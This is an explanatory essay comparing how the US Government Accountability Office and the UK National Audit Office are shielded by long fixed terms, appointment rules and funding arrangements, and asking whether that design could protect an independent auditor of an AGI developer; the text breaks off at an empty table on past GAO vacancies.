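# Legislative audit offices protected by long fixed terms, and whether their design could protect an AGI developer's auditor

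## What legislative auditors do and what threatens them

A legislative auditor examines the executive's spending and performance and reports to the legislature. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), led by the Comptroller General, does this in the United States, and the National Audit Office (NAO), led by the Comptroller and Auditor General (C&AG), does it in the United Kingdom. Each head serves one long term, 15 years in the US and 10 in the UK, which the president or prime minister cannot end alone.

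### Why it matters who picks the auditor

An auditor checks someone's account of their own affairs against the evidence and gives a third party an opinion on it. When a company's directors report a profit, for instance, the auditor goes through invoices, bank records and the assumptions behind the estimates, and tells the shareholders whether the report is fair. The shareholders need this because they can't do the checking themselves. For the same reason, they mostly can't check the auditor's work and have to rely on a signed opinion.

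If the organisation under audit (the auditee) picks the auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to renew the contract, a harsh opinion may cost the auditor next year's fee. A lenient one usually has no consequences for the auditor until something collapses. This matters even if nobody takes a bribe. The auditee can pass over firms with a reputation for being difficult, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to concede the close calls, which are common in any large audit. Readers of a clean opinion can't tell whether the auditee earned it or shopped around for an auditor who would give it.

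A legislative auditor answers to an outside body, meaning an institution, separate from the auditee, that appoints, funds or can remove the auditor, or receives its reports. The GAO answers to Congress, and the NAO answers to Parliament, chiefly the House of Commons. Legislatures have their own reason to want honest answers, because they approve the money that the executive spends.

The arrangement makes auditors independent of the executive, which is what "independent" means in both countries, but they can still depend heavily on the legislature. Orice Williams Brown, the GAO's acting head, told a Senate subcommittee that requests and mandates from Congress take up 95 percent or more of the office's resources (Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). The C&AG has more freedom. He must have regard to proposals from the Public Accounts Committee, the Commons committee that questions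 officials on his reports, but he decides what to examine.

### Financial audits, performance audits and legal opinions

In a financial audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether a body's accounts are true and fair. Financial audits make up most of the NAO's work by number. It certified 413 sets of accounts in 2025-26, including those of every central government department, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). On 20 November 2026, for example, the NAO published its financial audit report on the Department for Education. In most of these audits, the C&AG also gives a "regularity" opinion on whether the body raised and spent its money as Parliament intended.

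The GAO does not audit every department's books in this way. In November 2026, the Pentagon failed its ninth annual financial audit in a row, a result published in an inspector general's report, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). "Failed" here means that the auditors gave no opinion because they could not get enough evidence to judge whether the department's statements were reliable, not that they found theft.

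A performance audit (value-for-money audit in the UK) examines whether the executive spent money economically, efficiently and effectively. It can find that money was wasted even when the accounts are accurate. One GAO report of late 2026 concerned a warehouse in suburban Detroit that the Department of Homeland Security had bought for use as a detention facility. According to Senator Gary Peters's summary of the findings in FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, the department paid up to five times what the property was worth and then found it completely unsuitable. The NAO published 61 value-for-money reports in 2025-26, including one on how several departments together run the asylum system. The NAO's remit covers how well the government carries out a policy, but not whether the policy was a good idea.

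The Pentagon illustrates the difference between the two kinds of audit. Two weeks after the failed financial audit, the GAO published a report on how the department manages fraud risk. The GAO's staff had found no document giving the Pentagon's comptroller the power to make the Army, Navy and Air Force follow his financial policies, according to International Business Times UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers*. A financial audit would not have settled whether he had that power, because it gives an opinion only on the department's financial statements.

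The GAO's most combative work is issuing legal opinions on spending. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts the executive's withholding of money that Congress has appropriated, known as impoundment, and the GAO rules on whether particular freezes violate the Act. By December 2026 it had found 12 violations by the Trump administration's budget office, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say Whether His Administration* (2026). The Act also allows the Comptroller General, under certain conditions, to sue for the release of withheld money.

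The NAO has no close equivalent to an impoundment ruling. The nearest are the regularity opinion and the C&AG's old power to approve money before it leaves the Exchequer, the government's central account. Both are less conspicuous. A regularity opinion is attached to a set of accounts after the year has ended, whereas an impoundment ruling can come during a dispute between Congress and the president.

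### Where the two offices came from

Before 1866, Britain divided the work between two sets of officials. The Comptroller of the Exchequer controlled the issue of money to the government, and the Commissioners for Audit examined the accounts afterwards and presented them to the Treasury. The Exchequer and Audit Departments Act 1866 combined the two roles in one new official, which is why the title is Comptroller and Auditor General (C&AG). The C&AG would authorise the issue of money, examine how departments had spent it and report the results to Parliament.

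The rest was added in stages, which are described in the notes to the most recent statute, HM Treasury's *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* (2011). The National Audit Act 1983 created the NAO, provided for value-for-money examinations and set up the Public Accounts Commission, a statutory body of MPs that reviews the NAO's budget and oversees the office. The Commission is separate from the Public Accounts Committee. The 2011 Act replaced the C&AG's unlimited term with a single ten-year term and gave the NAO a board with a majority of non-executives.

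Until 1921, the US federal government's auditors worked inside the Treasury. The Budget and Accounting Act of that year moved the powers of the Treasury's comptroller and its six auditors to a new General Accounting Office, according to Hathorn's *Comptroller General of the United States*. The office is part of the legislative branch and assists Congress, and its head, the Comptroller General, has had a 15-year term since the start. Its early power came from "settling" accounts, which meant that the Comptroller General could judge whether a payment was lawful and disallow it if it wasn't. The office later put more emphasis on evaluating whole programmes, and in 2004 it was renamed the Government Accountability Office.

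The GAO is now much larger than the NAO. Congress appropriated $811.9 million for it in fiscal 2026, and receipts from other sources brought the total to $903.3 million, enough for 3,353 full-time equivalent staff by Brown's figures. By November, the Associated Press was reporting a workforce of nearly 3,000. The NAO has around 1,100 people and a net operating cost of £110 million.

Both offices report large returns on their work. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) puts the financial benefits of its work at $62.5 billion for fiscal 2026, and the NAO claims £2.6 billion for 2025, or £24 for every pound of its net spending. These are the offices' own figures, and they are not a reliable basis for ranking the two.

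### The two offices side by side

The American rules on appointment, term and removal in this table come from *Title 31—Money and Finance* of the US Code, as published by govinfo. The British rules come from HM Treasury's notes to the 2011 Act.

| | GAO (Comptroller General) | NAO (C&AG) |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A commission of ten congressional leaders recommends at least three people; the president nominates; the Senate must consent | The prime minister moves a motion in the Commons with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee; the monarch appoints |
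| Term | 15 years, once only | 10 years, once only |
| Removal | Impeachment, or a joint resolution of Congress on one of five listed grounds, after notice and the chance of a hearing | The monarch, on an address of both Houses |
| Funding | Yearly appropriation by Congress, plus receipts and fees | Yearly vote by Parliament on an estimate that the Public Accounts Commission has reviewed, plus some audit fees; the C&AG's own pay needs no yearly vote |
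| Reporting line | Congress, mostly through its committees | House of Commons; the Public Accounts Committee uses the reports, and the Public Accounts Commission oversees the office |

In the removal row, a joint resolution is a measure that passes both houses of Congress and then needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. An address of both Houses is a formal request by the Commons and the Lords to the monarch.

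In Britain, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee must agree to the government's choice of auditor. By convention the chair comes from an opposition party, so the opposition can veto that choice. The American commission includes the leaders of both parties in both houses, but it only recommends candidates.

### Six ways to bend an auditor

An auditee can try to get a more lenient audit in roughly six ways, and auditors have a protection against each, at least in theory.

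- Cut the money. An office with half the staff finds less, and the threat of a cut may be enough. The protection is to let the outside body settle the budget instead of the auditee. It leaves the auditor exposed to the outside body's own temper: in 2025, according to a report on ArcaMax, members of the House tried and failed to cut the GAO's funding nearly in half and to restrict its power to sue over impounded funds.
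- Choose a friend. A sympathetic auditor needs no further pressure. Shared appointment is meant to stop this, with the legislature, and ideally both main parties in it, having a say before the executive does. A long vacancy can also suit an auditee, if an acting head has less standing to pick a fight.
- Dangle a next job. An auditor who hopes for a second term, or for a good post in government afterwards, has something to lose by being blunt. Both countries therefore allow one term only. The UK also bars a former C&AG for two years from Crown posts and from working for bodies that the C&AG audits, with a narrow exception for the equivalent audit posts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.
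- Threaten dismissal. Here the protection is a removal procedure that the executive can't complete by itself, and in the American case a closed list of grounds as well.
- Withhold records. This is perhaps the cheapest method, since an official only has to be slow. Auditors need a legal right of access to documents and some means of enforcing it.
- Ignore the findings. An auditee can let the auditor report whatever she likes and then carry on as before. Against this the legislature can insist on publication, call officials in to explain themselves and demand a reply. The NAO supported 57 sessions of the Public Accounts Committee in 2025-26 for roughly this purpose.

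A designer needs to address every item on the list, not just the two or three easiest. An auditor who cannot be fired is still useless without documents, and full access to documents does little good if the auditor is loyal to the auditee. Anyone trying to pressure the auditor will probably turn to whichever route is least well defended.

Something like this seems to be happening to the GAO. Its last permanent head, Gene Dodaro, retired in December 2025 after 15 years in that post, and an acting head has run the office since. President Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, deputy director for management at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office whose spending freezes the GAO has repeatedly found unlawful. The commission's usual review did not take place, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. In the same story, Senator Peters complained that the budget office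 had refused to cooperate with GAO audits during Ueland's time there. Ueland told senators he would be nonpartisan, and on 1 December 2026 a Senate committee voted 8 to 7 to send his nomination to the full Senate.

Within about two years, the office has faced a fight over its funding, a disputed appointment and, if Peters is right, a refusal to cooperate, all without anyone removing a Comptroller General. This suggests that a strong rule against dismissal still leaves an auditee many other ways to try to weaken its auditor. It doesn't show that the removal rules held, because Dodaro's term was running out anyway and there was little reason to test them.

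The rules that protect a good auditor from the executive also protect a poor one. Sir John Bourn became C&AG in 1988, when the post had no fixed term, and stayed until January 2008, leaving after a row over his travel and restaurant bills. The ten-year limit came out of a review that the Public Accounts Commission began in 2007. Both offices now have someone checking them. The Commission appoints an external auditor for the NAO, and the GAO has an inspector general, although the Comptroller General appoints and can remove that person.

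An AGI developer, meaning a company or state project building AI meant to match or exceed people at most intellectual work, could try all six of these methods on an auditor it hired to examine its safety and security. Could tying the auditor to a body outside the developer block enough of these methods to protect the auditor? A private company has no legislature voting its budget each year, so which body could do for its auditor what Congress does for the GAO and Parliament does for the NAO?

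## Choosing the body the auditor answers to, and how it is paid for

Congress and Parliament each give their auditor a legal status outside the executive and vote the office's budget. Any institution that took their place would have to do both. In both countries the budget is the weaker part, because the legislature can vote to withhold it.

### An officer of the Commons who takes no orders from MPs

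Under section 12 of HM Treasury's 2011 Act, the C&AG is an officer of the House of Commons and not "the servant or agent of the Crown". The Crown here roughly means the executive, so ministers can't direct the C&AG's work as they can direct the work of civil servants, who are servants of the Crown. He also can't sit in the House of Lords or hold any other post that the Crown fills, so the prime minister can't offer him a peerage or a second job while he is in office.

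The C&AG is also a "corporation sole", a legal person consisting of whoever holds the office at the time. His powers and obligations pass automatically to the next holder, so an auditee can't escape an agreement with the C&AG by waiting for him to leave.

All this separates the auditor from ministers, but an officer of the House might still have to do what MPs tell him. Section 17 deals with that by giving the C&AG "complete discretion" in carrying out his functions, including whether and how to conduct a value-for-money examination. The limits are mild, in that he must aim to work efficiently and cost-effectively and have regard to professional auditing standards as he considers appropriate. He must also obey other statutes, so he can't decline to audit a department's accounts where the law requires it.

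His duty to "have regard to" the Public Accounts Committee's proposals means, in practice, that he must consider each one properly but can turn it down. The committee can't order an examination or forbid one. Its inability to forbid one probably matters more, since MPs from the governing party may prefer that some subjects stay unexamined.

The phrase "complete discretion" doesn't guarantee much by itself. The 2011 Act also uses it for the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances. The OBR has complete discretion over its main duty, but it must act consistently with guidance in a charter that the Treasury writes and the Commons approves. The guidance can cover the timing of forecasts, but not the methods. The Act also bars the OBR from considering the effects of alternative policies. The exceptions to the C&AG's complete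 discretion are far weaker, and anyone copying the British model should copy those exceptions along with the phrase.

### Work that Congress commissions

The GAO belongs to the legislative branch, and Congress has much more control over its agenda. Congress can ask for work through a mandate, which is a requirement, usually in a statute, that the GAO examine something, or through a request from a committee or a member. Under Title 31 of the US Code, the Comptroller General can begin an evaluation on his own initiative, but he must carry one out when either house orders it or a committee with jurisdiction over the programme asks.

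These commissions take up at least 95 percent of the GAO's resources. On Brown's figures for fiscal 2026, that left the GAO at most about $45 million for subjects it chose itself.

An auditor that works at legislators' request does get their attention. Brown counted more than 30 provisions in the fiscal 2026 spending bills that drew on the GAO's findings and recommendations. But if a subject embarrasses both parties, there may be nobody willing to request an audit of it. A C&AG can start work on such a subject anyway, whereas a Comptroller General has to fit it in between requests.

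The minority party can also request work from the GAO. By Brown's count, the GAO routinely works for the chairs or ranking members (the most senior minority-party members) of more than 90 percent of Congress's standing committees. The opposition can therefore ask the auditor questions that the majority would rather avoid, which makes the GAO harder to steer than the 95 percent figure suggests.

The executive can also use an auditor's place in the legislature as an argument for ignoring it. The White House budget office contends that the GAO has no authority over the administration because it belongs to the legislative branch (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). This is a weak objection to auditing itself, since an auditor can examine an organisation and report on it without any power to give it orders. It is a stronger objection to the GAO's power to sue over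 impounded money, because the GAO is then asking a court to make the executive act, not just informing Congress.

### How the NAO gets its money

Most British public bodies negotiate their budgets with the Treasury. The NAO doesn't. It is outside the Treasury's Spending Review, the exercise that sets departments' budgets, and gets its spending authority through the Public Accounts Commission instead, as the National Audit Office's *NAO Main Estimate 2026-27* (2026) explains. Section 23 of the 2011 Act lays down the steps for each financial year:

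1. The NAO and the C&AG jointly prepare an estimate of the resources that the office will use, including what the C&AG needs for his own functions.
2. The NAO's chair and the C&AG jointly submit the estimate to the Public Accounts Commission.
3. The Commission reviews it and must have regard to any advice from the Public Accounts Committee or the Treasury.
4. The Commission lays the estimate before the House of Commons, with any changes it considers appropriate.
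5. Parliament provides the money.

The Treasury, which the NAO audits, can comment on the NAO's budget but can't settle it. In the 2026-27 budget round, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee wrote to the Public Accounts Commission on 12 February 2026. The Treasury gave its advice on 4 March, which the Commission published as *Letter from the Treasury Officer of Accounts to the Chair* (2026). The Commission's chair then wrote to the C&AG about the estimate on 21 April.

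The Commission also scrutinises the NAO's performance and appoints the non-executive members of its board, according to the National Audit Office's *Governance of the NAO*. But its strongest power over the office is probably the power to change the estimate, because the Act sets no limit on how far the Commission can cut it.

For 2026-27 the National Audit Office (NAO) proposed to spend £153.2 million on audit and assurance work, 3.5 percent more than the year before. It expected £40.3 million of income, leaving Parliament to provide £112.9 million. By the NAO's own calculation, that net figure was up 0.6 percent in cash and down 1.5 percent after inflation. The office also wanted £4.5 million for capital spending, mostly to replace IT devices and maintain its London building. All these figures still needed the Commission's approval. Since the NAO itself proposed the real-terms cut, it is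 poor evidence that anyone was underfunding the office, though an office may well ask only for what it expects to get.

The income line was due to rise by 12.6 percent and would cover about a quarter of the cost of the work. Part of it comes from audit fees. Fees from bodies that the C&AG audits by law are fairly harmless, because those bodies can't take their business elsewhere. But section 16 of the Act also allows the C&AG to provide services to anyone by agreement, and those customers can leave. If such work became a large part of the NAO's income, the NAO would again face some of the usual commercial pressure on auditors.

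The C&AG's own pay is set and funded separately. Before an appointment, the prime minister and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee jointly agree the salary, pension and other benefits, none of which may depend on performance. They can include a formula for later adjustments. The money comes from the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, as a standing charge that needs no yearly vote.

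Each of these rules removes a way of putting pressure on the C&AG. With terms agreed in advance, he doesn't have to ask anyone for a rise in the middle of a difficult audit, at least if the formula is sensible. A performance bonus would give whoever judged his work influence over the findings. The standing charge means MPs can't cut his salary by voting down the NAO's estimate.

The same Fund also pays if the C&AG, the NAO or its staff become liable to an outsider for a breach of duty in an audit. Without this rule, an aggrieved auditee could threaten the office's budget by suing. The Fund doesn't cover the office's ordinary costs, however, so a hostile Parliament could leave the C&AG with hardly any staff, even though it couldn't cut his salary without changing the law.

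### How the GAO gets its money

The GAO needs a new appropriation every fiscal year. The White House budget office normally decides what each federal agency may ask for, but Title 31 makes an exception for Congress and its agencies, including the GAO. Their proposed appropriations must go into the president's budget "without change", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026), and a provision in the fiscal 2012 spending act applied the same rule to later amendments. The budget office therefore can't trim the GAO's request before Congress sees it.

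The request then goes through the ordinary appropriations process. Subcommittees in the House and Senate hold hearings, each chamber's committee writes its own version of the bill, both chambers have to agree on one text, and the president signs or vetoes it. To block the GAO's money, the president would have to veto the whole bill, which also funds Congress itself and often several other parts of the government.

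Brown asked for $860 million for fiscal 2027, an increase of 5.9 percent, but still planned to cut the workforce to 3,210 full-time equivalents. That was 4.2 percent fewer than in fiscal 2026 and 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. The GAO's appropriation had stayed flat since 2024 while pay and health insurance costs rose. Its other funding, such as reimbursements for audits and supplemental funds for disaster work, was falling from $91 million to $50 million in a year, which cancelled most of the proposed increase. The GAO's total budget would have grown by only $7 million, less than 1 percent.

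House Republicans wanted far less than that. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $611.9 million for the GAO, $200 million below its current funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). The vote was 34 to 28, and an amendment from the committee's Democrats to give the GAO more money failed by 33 votes to 27.

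The bill would also stop the GAO from suing over impounded funds unless both houses of Congress first authorised the lawsuit in a concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. A majority in either chamber could therefore block a lawsuit by not taking up the resolution. A Democratic attempt to remove this clause failed by 34 votes to 28, according to the Congressional Research Service.

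In November, Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, released a draft with the full $860 million and no restriction on lawsuits, Heller reported. By then the government was running on a stopgap law that kept spending largely at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December. Negotiations were still deadlocked on 20 November, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), so Congress had not settled the request.

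Something similar had happened the year before. In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted 6 to 4 to cut the GAO's budget nearly in half, from $811.9 million to $415 million for fiscal 2026 (MeriTalk, *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget, Democrats Cry Foul*). The full committee approved the bill that week on a party-line vote of 34 to 28 (Roll Call, *House appropriators approve Legislative Branch bill with GAO cuts*, 2025). Two weeks later, Senate appropriators kept the GAO at $811.9 million (Roll Call, *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts*, 2025). Congress enacted the Senate's figure in November.

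| GAO appropriation | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House committee's bill | About half the previous level ($415 million in the subcommittee's version) | $611.9 million |
| Senate appropriators' figure | $811.9 million | $860 million, in the chair's draft |
| Final outcome | $811.9 million | Undecided in late November 2026 |

Democrats called the 2025 cut political retribution for the GAO's findings that President Trump had illegally withheld appropriated money, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). The timing and the 2026 bill's clause about lawsuits both fit that reading, since the clause would save hardly any money and applies only to the power the White House most dislikes.

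### What happened when factories stopped paying their own auditors

We can't tell from the GAO and the NAO how much it matters that auditees neither choose nor pay their auditors, because there is no comparable government whose departments hire their own. A field experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to an answer (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

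Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire private auditors, who were supposed to measure emissions three times a year and report them to the state's regulator. The rules included some safeguards. For example, an audit firm could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But the factory still chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

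The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to do the job properly and make a modest profit.
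- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, known as back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at factories under the old rules to check the auditors' reports there. The auditors had reported 7 percent of readings for particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys as above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where a factory looks compliant but not suspiciously clean.

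Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the readings under the old rules falsely showed a factory as compliant, compared with about 5 percent under the new rules. The drop can't be explained by the firms that signed up for the new scheme being more honest, since some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied.

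Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average, and the spread here was large. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit at factories that discharged without further treatment. Almost all of the clear improvement was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

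The pollution result is less secure than the false-reporting result. A few factories under the old rules had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine, partly because those factories had records of earlier violations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the back-checks or the incentive pay. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee but no back-checks could keep the fee and still take a bribe. Without random assignment, auditors could still attract customers through a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Reported pollution jumped just as incentive pay began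 in the second year, which is some separate evidence for its effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

A legislative auditor already has rough equivalents of the first two changes, since the law decides who audits a department and the department can't vary the auditor's budget. Back-checks are harder to reproduce, because a second engineer can simply measure the same chimney again, but there's no equally simple way to check a judgement about whether a ministry spent its money well. The study's results also depended on a regulator that acted on bad reports. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories.

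The results convinced the regulator to adopt part of the scheme. It issued guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. But one feature of the experiment would be difficult to make permanent. The central pool was money that the researchers had raised for the study, so the people who controlled it, unlike a legislature, had no reason to want a lenient or a harsh audit.

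### Does an outside body only move the dependence?

A sceptic could say that removing the auditor from the auditee's control only puts it under another body's control. If the executive's party controls the legislature, the legislature may want the same things as the executive, and it can underfund the auditor or steer it towards convenient subjects.

The American record gives the sceptic considerable support. In two consecutive years, House committee members from the president's party voted for deep cuts to the GAO, which kept ruling against the president. But the 2025 cut didn't become law, mainly because of the Senate, which the same party controlled. Senate Republicans were less willing to fight over it, and a spending bill generally needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, which gives the minority some say. So the GAO was protected because several separate groups had to agree to a cut. Being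 outside the executive wouldn't have been enough if a single House committee had controlled its budget.

The same arrangement protects much less against a gradual loss of funding. When Congress can't agree on a budget, it tends to extend last year's figure, which buys a little less each year as costs rise. The GAO's planned workforce for fiscal 2027 was a tenth smaller than in 2024, even though Congress had never voted to cut its appropriation in that time. An opponent of the auditor may have more success prolonging a budget stalemate than proposing a cut that attracts publicity.

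An auditor funded year by year can also lose weeks of work to a dispute unrelated to auditing. According to the Congressional Research Service, many activities of legislative-branch agencies had to stop from 1 October 2025, when fiscal 2026 began without an appropriation, until the funding law of 12 November.

A threatened cut could also make the auditor more cautious, even if it never passes. If that happened at the GAO, it didn't show in the most contentious cases. In late September 2026, with the House committee's second bill still pending, the GAO concluded that the president can't let money expire by proposing to cancel it just before the end of the fiscal year. The president had done this with $810 million a few days earlier. Russ Vought, the White House budget director, accused the GAO of becoming "hyper partisan", according to Steptoe's newsletter of 2 October. An office afraid for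 its budget would probably have found a reason to delay that opinion. Outsiders can't see whether the GAO dropped or softened less prominent work.

Britain has had no comparable fight, but its legal protection for the NAO's budget is arguably weaker. A government normally has a majority in the Commons, and in March 2026 six of the Public Accounts Commission's nine members belonged to Labour, the governing party. One of the six was the Leader of the House, a cabinet minister. Seven of the nine can't be ministers, and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, by convention an opposition MP, automatically has a seat. These rules make it awkward for a government to cut the budget quietly, but they wouldn't stop one whose MPs were willing to vote for the cut. The NAO may have avoided such a fight so far mostly through custom, or because its reports rarely threaten a government as directly as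 an impoundment ruling does.

Britain's only clear advantage over the US is that its auditor is better protected from legislators steering its work. Whoever controls the Commons can't tell the C&AG what to examine, so a hostile majority would have to cut the whole office's budget to avoid one unwelcome report. In the US, members of Congress can fill the GAO's timetable with other work. Their ordinary requests and mandates already fill most of it, even without a bad motive.

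On balance, it still seems better for an auditor to depend on a legislature than on the organization it audits, because control of a legislature changes hands. Republicans who weaken the GAO under a Republican president would want it restored under a Democratic one, and *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), by another law firm, Akin, forecast that Democrats would take control of Congress in January 2027 and gain much more influence over the unfinished spending bills. The factories in Gujarat, by contrast, never had any reason to want a stricter auditor. This argument is weaker where one party expects to govern indefinitely, since that party doesn't expect to need a strong auditor while in opposition.

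An auditor's supporters can also make it look partisan. During the House committee's debate in May 2026, Rosa DeLauro, its senior Democrat, proposed giving the Comptroller General the White House budget office's unspent money from earlier years, but the committee voted this down by 34 to 27. Had it passed, the GAO would have taken money from an office whose conduct it judges, and Vought's charge of partisanship would have been easier to believe. An auditor that one party always funds generously and the other always tries to cut will struggle to look neutral, however careful its work is.

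Taking the auditor's funding out of yearly politics altogether would make both sudden cuts and slow erosion harder. Parliament could pay for the whole NAO from the Consolidated Fund, as it already does for the C&AG's salary, or Congress could set the GAO's budget by a formula for several years at a time. But either change would also remove the regular review of whether the auditor is spending the money well, and the row over Sir John Bourn's expenses showed that auditors need that scrutiny too. A compromise is to guarantee a minimum budget, enough to complete the audits that the law requires, and have the outside body review anything above it each year. The guarantee would need to rise with the auditor's costs, or a few years of inflation would have much the same effect as a cut.

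## Appointing the auditor and filling a vacancy

An audit office with a secure budget may still go easy on the executive if the executive chose a sympathetic person to run it. Legislators help choose the auditor in both countries, but only Britain normally gives a member of the opposition a veto.

### The two procedures

From 1921 to 1980, the president nominated a Comptroller General and the Senate voted on the nominee, as it does for most senior federal posts. A 1980 law put a selection commission in front of those two steps. Under section 703 of Title 31, in the text that govinfo publishes, the order is now:

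1. A vacancy creates a commission of ten members of Congress. They are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate (by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator), the majority and minority leaders of both houses, and the chair and ranking member of each house's committee on government operations.
2. The commission recommends at least three people. The president may ask it for more names.
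3. The president nominates someone.
4. The Senate votes on the nominee, who needs a simple majority.

The minority party in each house has two of the ten seats. A party that controls both houses therefore has six seats to the other's four, and if each party controls one house, they have five each. Section 703 sets no deadline or voting rule for the commission, and nothing happens automatically if the commission proposes no names.

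The British procedure, in section 11 of HM Treasury's 2011 Act, is shorter. Once the chair of the Public Accounts Committee has agreed to a candidate, the prime minister asks the Commons to vote for an address to the monarch, who then makes the appointment. The House of Lords has no vote. A government can usually expect to win the Commons vote, so the opposition's only real chance to stop a candidate is for the chair to refuse. The chair doesn't need the committee's approval for either decision.

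However, section 11 doesn't mention the chair's party. The chair is an opposition MP by convention, and a majority of MPs could change that without amending the Act. If one of the government's own MPs became chair, the government could comply with section 11 and still choose its auditor freely.

### Does the president have to choose from the commission's list?

Section 703 doesn't settle whether the president must choose from the commission's list. The commission "shall recommend" candidates and the president appoints with the Senate's consent, but no clause expressly limits the president to those candidates. Even people who condemn the 2026 nomination disagree about the rule. In *Sinister Plot to Install ‘Project 2025’ Operative Is Busted*, Greenblatt (2026), who used to be an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency, accepts that presidents may nominate someone of their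 own choosing. But The Contrarian's *Congress Can’t Let the President Muzzle Its Watchdog* describes the president as selecting a nominee from the commission's candidates.

Congress asked the commission to recommend at least three names and let the president request more, but he probably doesn't have to choose from the list. "Recommend" normally means to give advice, although neither rule has much point if he can nominate anyone he likes. The 1980 law had the commission submit names to the president "for consideration". Congress dropped those words as surplus when it reorganised Title 31 in 1982, so it probably didn't mean to make the list any more binding than before. The Constitution also gives the president the power to nominate senior officers, and a court might not let Congress reduce that power to a choice among three people.

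The permissive reading therefore seems stronger. Under it, a president may turn down the commission's candidates, but the commission must still find some. A president who passes over three vetted people has to explain why his own candidate is better. If the commission never looks for anyone, senators have nobody to compare the nominee with.

### Who runs the GAO in the meantime

When the top post is empty, the Deputy Comptroller General fills in. The president also appoints the deputy, after a recommendation from the same kind of commission, which the Comptroller General joins as an eleventh member. If both posts are empty, a GAO officer or employee whom the Comptroller General has designated serves as acting head, under a rule that dates from 1944.

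This keeps the president from choosing a temporary head. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets him do so in most federal agencies, but it excludes the GAO. If he refuses to nominate anyone, someone the last Comptroller General picked keeps running the office, and section 703 sets no time limit on this. The president can put his own choice in charge only if the Senate confirms a nominee.

But an acting head may want the permanent job. When David Walker resigned as Comptroller General in March 2008, he appointed Gene Dodaro to act in his place, and Dodaro did so until he got the permanent post in late 2010. During that time, the executive's auditor was also a possible candidate for a post that the president fills. The ban on second terms is meant to remove this kind of pressure, whether or not it affected Dodaro's work.

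An acting head might also avoid the biggest fights. The Contrarian points out that the GAO has not sued over withheld money under its interim leadership. This is weak evidence of timidity, because the GAO didn't sue the Trump administration in Dodaro's last year either. And Orice Williams Brown was acting head in September 2026, when the office issued the opinion on expiring funds that angered Russ Vought.

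### Earlier vacancies

The first Comptroller General's term ended in 1936. President Franklin Roosevelt, who wanted to break up the office, left it without a permanent head until 1939. The assistant Comptroller General (now called the deputy) ran it in the meantime. No commission existed then, so Congress had no formal way to start a search itself.

*Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) describes the commission's first search under the 1980 law, which went smoothly. In 1981, the commission voted to recommend eight candidates to President Reagan, who nominated one of them, Charles Bowsher.

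The next two searches were slower. After Bowsher left in 1996, the commission interviewed several people and deliberated for months but couldn't agree. Republicans and Democrats each sent President Clinton a list, and Clinton had his own. Walker was on all three lists and got the job. After Walker resigned, the commission set up a website to take applications and interviewed about 20 candidates, by Krawzak's count. It again couldn't agree, and in 2010 each party sent President Obama its own list.

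During that search, Congress was also debating whether to cut the Comptroller General's pension, which pays the full final salary for life to someone who completes the term and reaches 65. In *The Comptroller General Position* (2009), a National Academy of Public Administration panel advised keeping the pension. The panel didn't think it was essential to independence, but feared that cutting it would deter good candidates.

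| Permanent head left | Time without one | The search | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
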